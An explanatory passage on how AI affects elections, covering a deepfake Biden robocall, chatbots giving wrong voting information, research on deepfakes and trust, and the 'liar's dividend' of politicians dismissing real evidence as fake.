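The fake Biden call reached up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire, according to Tech Policy Press, but nobody has shown how many of them stayed home. Chatbots can also mislead voters by accident, probably on a larger scale. Pew's survey implies that more than 20 million American adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. If a tenth of them asked one question about how or when to vote, and 5 to 8% of the answers were wrong, as in Greene's tests, 100,000 to 160,000 people got a wrong answer. Many would have noticed the error or checked elsewhere, so the number who lost their vote is unknown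 but must be far smaller.

Evidence on trust is more mixed. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people versions of a deepfake video in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Few people were convinced that it was real, but more were unsure when the video left out the part revealing that it was fake. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty, so people who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to feel unsure. The experiment also measured trust only once, straight after the video. Whether years of deepfakes reduce trust in elections is an open question, and the finding on alarmist warnings suggests that news coverage of deepfakes could be responsible for some of any loss of trust.

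Politicians can also use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photo of the crowd at one of her rallies. The Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that thousands of people had seen the crowd and that journalists had taken their own pictures.

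Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether this tactic works in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, and some also saw a statement in which the politician called the story false. Politicians who denied the story got more support than those who said nothing or apologised. Denials worked against written reports but not against video. The experiments ran before convincing AI video was easy to make, so denials may now work better against video.

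People can dismiss real evidence as fake without using any AI content, as long as their audience knows such content exists. This is easiest to get away with when there are few witnesses. Trump's claim about the crowd was simple to disprove, but it would be much harder to prove that a secret recording of a phone call is real, because often only the people on the call know what they said, and one of them has a reason to lie.
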